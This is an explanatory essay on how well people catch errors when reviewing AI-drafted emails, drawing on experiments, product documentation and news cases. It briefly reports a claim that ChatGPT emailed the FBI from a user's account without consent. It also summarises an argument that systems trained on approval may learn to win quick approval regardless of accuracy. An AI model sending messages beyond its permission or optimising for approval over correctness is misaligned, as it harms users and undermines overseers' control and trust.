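A warning that AI can make mistakes is the simplest aid and probably the most common. Jain and colleagues displayed several such warnings, and people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. Every version of the assistant carried warnings, so the study couldn't test whether they helped a little, but other evidence is discouraging. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers didn't reliably edit more after a warning. In research on the Moses illusion, the failure to notice a false detail in a question, people still missed such details when they knew that some questions were faulty.

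*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a hopeful result from a study in which warnings about AI error made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. Avoiding a bias is a different task from spotting a specific error, such as a wrong date.

Telling people how accurate a system is affects their behaviour. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed the same AI system more when they believed it was highly accurate than when they believed it wasn't. But a lower accuracy figure would make Tom doubt every draft more, including the sound ones, without helping him tell good drafts from bad.

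Highlighting could be more useful because it shows the reviewer where to look, but that depends on whether the AI system is less confident when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The rate was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%.

The results from Jain and colleagues give a better idea of what a reviewer might gain. Their assistant's 280 least confident verdicts made up 15% of the total but included about 47% of its wrong ones. If people took over only those sentences, accuracy across the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% if they also saw the quotations. Both improvements relied on the majority verdict of several people, which an office wouldn't normally have. Highlighting the doubtful verdicts would also have left about half of the mistakes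 unmarked, because the assistant was more confident in those.

Shi and colleagues had less success when they used confidence to choose between human and AI answers. They tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate source. In some of the robot questions, the AI system gave the same wrong answer every time, so its confidence gave no reason to ask a person.

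A reviewer may also assume an unmarked passage is safe. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a related approach with clinicians, in which an AI system withholds its low-confidence predictions. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, cases that clinicians wrongly judged to be clear.

Showing a score can also make reviewers less accurate. When the assistant was wrong in the study by Jain and colleagues, people shown a verdict with a confidence score were significantly less accurate than people without help. A verdict alone had no significant effect, but that doesn't prove that the score caused the drop. In the three face-matching studies that Kokje and colleagues review, similarity scores didn't make people less likely to accept wrong advice. No published experiment seems to have tested how many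 errors reviewers catch when the doubtful passages in AI-drafted emails are highlighted.

### Planted errors as training

Tom gets little practice at catching errors if most drafts are sound. Suppose he reviews 50 drafts a day, one of them contains an error, and he catches a fifth of the errors. He will notice about one a week and learn nothing from the four he misses. If the shop planted two errors a day and told him which ones he had missed, he would get feedback on ten a week. The software would have to block any draft that still contained a planted error when he pressed send.

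There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind of training with AI drafts. The aircraft-monitoring experiments offer some support, since people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. Feedback from ordinary work might have the opposite effect. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people learned after each decision whether they had been right. They relied on the AI system more after its advice had repeatedly proved correct. Planted errors would at least give Tom some faulty drafts to learn from.

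If the shop always planted wrong dates, he could become very good at checking dates but no better at noticing a missing refund condition. He might also become too suspicious and change more of the sound drafts. A fair test would give a random half of the reviewers planted errors and feedback for a month, then have both halves review the same drafts with unfamiliar kinds of errors. It would need to count both the errors they caught and the correct passages they changed, and repeat the review some weeks after the training stopped.

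## Does reviewing drafts make outgoing email safe?

Training and better software might make Tom a better reviewer, but many organisations already treat a person's approval as safeguard enough. The argument for relying on it goes roughly like this:

1. The AI system sends nothing until a person acts.
2. The person reads the draft.
3. The person can see any errors from what they know and what is on the screen.
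4. The person corrects the errors.
5. So few harmful errors go out.

The argument that people will correct the errors they can see in a draft is incomplete, because they may not notice those errors. The Greek teachers had the marked answers in front of them and still left many grades far from fair.

Each step also has to work almost every time. Suppose Tom properly reads 80% of drafts, notices 80% of the errors in those and corrects 80% of the errors he notices. He corrects only 51% of all the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The number of errors sent also depends on how many the drafts contained, which the argument leaves out.

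### What holding a message achieves

Holding a message as a draft is a safeguard even if nobody reads it. If Tom never opens the reply to Mrs Ellison, she never receives the wrong date. In the Stanford data, nearly all the errors the AI checker reported were in drafts that clinicians discarded. Whatever the clinicians' reasons, patients never received those errors, as they would have if the system had sent its replies automatically.

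Holding a draft for review also leaves time to decide not to send it. Mrs Ellison may write again to cancel her order before Tom gets to the draft. But waiting has a small risk. Superhuman's *Auto Reminders & Auto Drafts* explains that the company's email program checks unsent drafts once a day and updates them if something has changed. Someone who reads a draft on Monday and sends it on Tuesday without rereading it may therefore send words they have never seen.

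It is fairly easy to check whether a product really holds messages for approval, because that depends on the software and not on anyone's attention. Superhuman tells users that its automatic drafts "are never sent automatically". Other tools can either hold messages or send them automatically. Anthropic's AI system Claude can send email from a Gmail account and by default asks for approval first, according to the company's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In Auto mode it can send without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* describes users' worries about emails going out unseen.

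Tom can't undo an email that Mrs Ellison has read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) asks only after doing something irreversible, the user has been notified but has no control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless puts sending an email at the middle of its three recommended levels of control. At that level, the agent acts without waiting for approval and tells the user, who is supposed to be able to undo the action.

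The *Guide* also suggests that developers consider dropping the approval step for actions that users always approve. That could be a mistake with email, because a reviewer who approves every draft without reading it leaves the same record as one whose drafts had no errors.

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Nobody seems to have verified the claim. If it is true, there was no draft to read, so careful reading couldn't have prevented the email. Using a tool that could only save drafts would have prevented it.

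### Reading and correcting

It is much harder to establish that people read what they send. Vohra reports in *Introducing*, the announcement of a new version of Superhuman's drafting feature, that users send 60% of the drafts unedited, though it isn't clear whether that is a share of all drafts or only of those they send. In an early study for *Content-Driven Local Response*, participants built 30% of their emails entirely from AI suggestions and did not edit them afterwards. Neither figure shows how many people sent emails without reading them, because a person can read a good draft carefully and find nothing to change.

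*As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) describes dozens of ChatGPT logs from city employees in Everett and Bellingham, obtained through a public records request. In one case, reported by RANGE Media, a Bellingham employee pasted a resident's email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged the concerns but said crews had been out ploughing. The city's reply added four words to the chatbot's text. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, called the chatbot a "springboard" and said that employees still apply discernment and critical thinking. That may be true here, since the employee supplied the main fact and could recognise it in the draft, but we can't tell from a four-word edit how carefully the employee reviewed it.

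A reviewer who finds an error may still fail to remove it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a screening for people with diabetes. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI-generated summary in his medical record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina instead, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". According to a health service representative, the employee who reviewed the summary noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version.

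The representative called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both could be right, because people regularly get distracted, and saving the wrong version does less harm when the original text is better. The AI system wrote a record, not an email, but Tom could easily make the same mistake by correcting the date in one window and pressing send in another.

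### What the makers tell users

Makers of email assistants mostly leave the checking to the user. In *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, updated in October 2026, Microsoft tells people to "review, edit, and verify anything it creates for you". Its instructions for writing a draft also put reviewing and editing before sending. A 2023 screenshot in Microsoft's *Copilot in Outlook* shows a notice in the corner of a draft that AI-generated content may be incorrect. In *How to Review AI-Generated Email Drafts Before Sending Them* (2025), Jotform asks users of its Gmail tool to make sure each draft is accurate and reflects what they want to say.

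Google warns that Gmail's AI features may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information, and that people shouldn't rely on them for legal, medical or financial advice. Its instructions for "Help me write", Gmail's drafting feature, cover how to create and polish a draft but don't include a step for checking its facts.

This advice is sensible, but Tom still doesn't know which of the six facts in a draft to look up, and experiments have found little benefit from general warnings. Some companies also advertise speed, which makes checking less likely. According to Superhuman's help page, users can send a draft "with one click", and Vohra puts the time saved at nine minutes per draft.

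A few features give more specific help. Gmail has a button that shows which emails and files the AI system used. Tom could open them to check a date, but if the system hadn't used the shop's returns policy, the button wouldn't show him that it should have. Superhuman's program leaves a blank when it can't infer a name or date, and alerts users who try to send a message with a blank still in it. A similar alert could have helped the physicians who signed 16 dictated notes with the transcriptionists' question marks still in them. Neither the blanks nor the alerts would do much about a wrong date that the system filled in without marking it as doubtful.

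### Four emails

How much review helps depends on the mistake, as four invented emails show.

In the first case, Tom is meeting a supplier on Thursday, but the draft says, "Looking forward to seeing you on Tuesday at 10." He probably knows the right day and can easily check his calendar, but he may not read the sentence closely enough to notice the error. Showing the calendar entry beside the draft would help, and ordinary software could compare the two days and flag the mismatch. The supplier also has a calendar and may write back to ask, so this mistake is the easiest of the four to correct after sending.

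The second is a quotation to a café for 40 chairs at £85 each, £3,400 in total. The current price is £95, so the total should be £3,800. Tom can't see this error unless he remembers the price or opens the price list. If he checks the multiplication instead, he will find it correct and may feel reassured. The café has little reason to point out an error in its favour.

For quotations, the shop would do better to have its software copy the price from the price list than to let the AI system write it. If the AI system does write it, Tom should look up the price every time. If these checks cost the same as his checks of delivery dates and catch the same share of errors, they save money when more than about one quotation in 900 is wrong by £400.

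The third is a note to Tom's colleague Priya, whose father has died: "Please accept our heartfelt condolences during this difficult time." The note contains no errors, and Tom may read it twice without wanting to change it. But Priya probably expects something more personal from someone who has worked beside her for six years, and Tom can't see that by checking the text. Or he may notice that the note is impersonal and send it anyway because he doesn't know what else to say. An AI checker is unlikely to help much. Tom should write at least one sentence about Priya or her father before he asks for a draft, or write the whole note himself.

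In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the equity office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, emailed students a message about caring for one another. Small print at the bottom cited ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times article *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reports that two deans and a graduate student had signed the message. Nicole Joseph, the associate dean, apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment". Both deans stepped back from their duties in the office during an investigation.

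The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* notes that the message also named no Vanderbilt services that students could contact for support. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the message mistakenly referred to several recent shootings when there had been only one. That seems a minor error at most, since the Los Angeles Times also called the attack "shootings".

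According to NBC Palm Springs' *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to write mass shooting email* (2023), the college's dean said the email had skipped the usual "multiple layers of review". Three people signed it, but it isn't known how many read it closely. Another reader might well have asked where students could get help. Proofreading would have done less to address the main complaint, which was about the use of a chatbot. Joseph's apology stood by the message and regretted only that a chatbot had helped to write it.

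In the fourth email, a teacher asks the school district's personnel office about leave to care for a parent. The draft reads, "You're entitled to 12 weeks, and we'll be happy to arrange it whenever you're ready." Suppose the law grants this leave only to people who apply in writing 30 days ahead. If the personnel officer doesn't know that, the draft looks complete, and the teacher may apply too late and lose the leave.

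This officer would benefit from a list of conditions for each kind of leave, standard wording that a lawyer has approved, or a rule that a specialist answers such questions, but not from reading the draft more slowly. Graham (2025), a human resources director for a school district, argues in an opinion piece that AI lacks the knowledge of local, state and federal law needed to give a solid answer about a particular personnel matter. Graham's evidence is a test with ChatGPT, and newer systems may have more legal knowledge, but the officer would still need some way to tell whether an answer was complete.

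### Why there are so few documented cases

The Vanderbilt message is the clearest documented case of an AI-drafted email that did harm after people approved it. The Bellingham reply is also well documented, but nothing suggests it was wrong or hurt anyone.

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that such emails are safe. People learned how Vanderbilt's message was written because the senders disclosed it, and how Bellingham's was written because reporters can request a city's records. A furniture shop's records aren't open to such requests, and Tom may never find out that he approved a wrong date.

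Office workers suspect that many AI errors get past review. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance firms. In it, 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The survey measured beliefs rather than counting errors, and it mainly concerned financial models and presentations. Some of the errors may never have left the firm, and Macabacus has an interest in the demand for better checks. But 85% of respondents said they spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, so people who don't check can't account for all the suspected errors.

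### From the clinic to the office

The physicians in Biro's simulation missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Tom might do better with much of his email. He knows when his own meetings are, he may have written to the same supplier for years, and an order record is shorter and simpler than a patient's chart. The physicians couldn't have known their patients, who were invented. Doctors also tend to have crowded inboxes. Hu and colleagues cite a 157% increase in patient messages during the COVID-19 pandemic and describe message work that often extends beyond normal hours.

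Other differences put the office at a disadvantage. A physician has spent years learning which symptoms are urgent, while Tom may have had a morning's training on returns. In the finance survey, 43% of junior staff said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of senior staff. More confident staff aren't necessarily more careless, but an office that has its newest employees review drafts can't assume they will be the most wary.

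A shop can tolerate more errors because the stakes are lower, but that also gives Tom less reason to look for them, and no professional body will hold him to account if he doesn't. Mistakes in a clinic are also more likely to be found later, since few people reread a shop's sent email. A nurse questioned the London patient's false diagnosis after reading his record when he came for a blood test, the day after he opened the letter.

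The medical catch rate therefore probably understates how often office workers would catch errors in facts they know or can look up at a glance, such as the day of a meeting, though it may overstate how often they would catch errors in conditions they have never learned. An office that wants its own figure could plant errors in 60 drafts and block any that still contained one when the reviewer pressed send. If reviewers caught 20, the catch rate would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 46%. This estimate is rough, but more informative than a record that somebody approved every message. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise recommends measuring how often people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they put things right, rather than checking only that the software has an approval button.

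### Whether reviewing wears down the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the usual design of AI agents undermines the people who are supposed to oversee them. Companies tell users to double-check the output but give them few means of doing it well. Users face a stream of approval requests, get tired and stop paying close attention. Over time they also lose the skills they need for checking, because the AI does the work that kept them in practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as the "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over when a system fails as the system becomes more capable.

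They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train their systems to get more of it, the systems may learn to produce text that people approve quickly, whether or not it is right. In email, the share of drafts that users send unedited could mislead developers in this way, because it rises both when the drafts get better and when users stop reading them.

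Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger for agents than for drafts. An agent may take dozens of steps that its user never sees, while Tom's whole draft fits on the screen. The researchers consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. But the user also evaluates an email draft before anything happens, so the objection is stronger for drafts. Their position paper draws on studies of other tasks and on people's own accounts, and it doesn't show that people who review email get worse at it over months. Tom could still plausibly forget the returns policy if he never has to explain it himself.

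They think better tools alone won't solve the problem, because tired people don't study explanations closely. They also recommend changing the job by adding breaks, regular work without AI, and planted errors, and by ending targets that reward volume. They advise against giving the review to someone who benefits when the output is approved. Tom is in that position if the shop counts how many emails he clears in an hour. Some of their other proposals, such as tracking whether people review faster while approving just as much, involve watching employees closely, and the authors acknowledge that employers could misuse the data.

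Poor review can still be better than none, but only if reviewers remove more errors than they introduce. Physicians who reviewed their dictated notes removed about half of the serious errors that remained.

The other reply is that review keeps someone answerable. If Tom approved the message, Mrs Ellison can complain to a person who has the authority to put things right. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026), says employers should treat AI like any other work tool, and that an employee who sends a client unreviewed AI text that causes serious damage can expect discipline. She distinguishes that employee from one who was trained, followed the policy, double-checked the information and still made a mistake.

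Being responsible for the email gives Tom a reason to check it, but he also needs the price list and time to read it. A reviewer who gets the blame for errors but can't safely reject a draft mainly protects the employer. Canadian HR Reporter describes an IBM survey in which 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI output.

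Mitchell and colleagues don't propose to abolish review, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. What an employer does because it has a reviewer matters more. Tom's check can only add protection if the shop would have connected its AI system to the order records anyway, provided he doesn't spoil good drafts. But if the shop skips the connection because Tom reads everything, his check has to make up for all the wrong dates the connection would have prevented.
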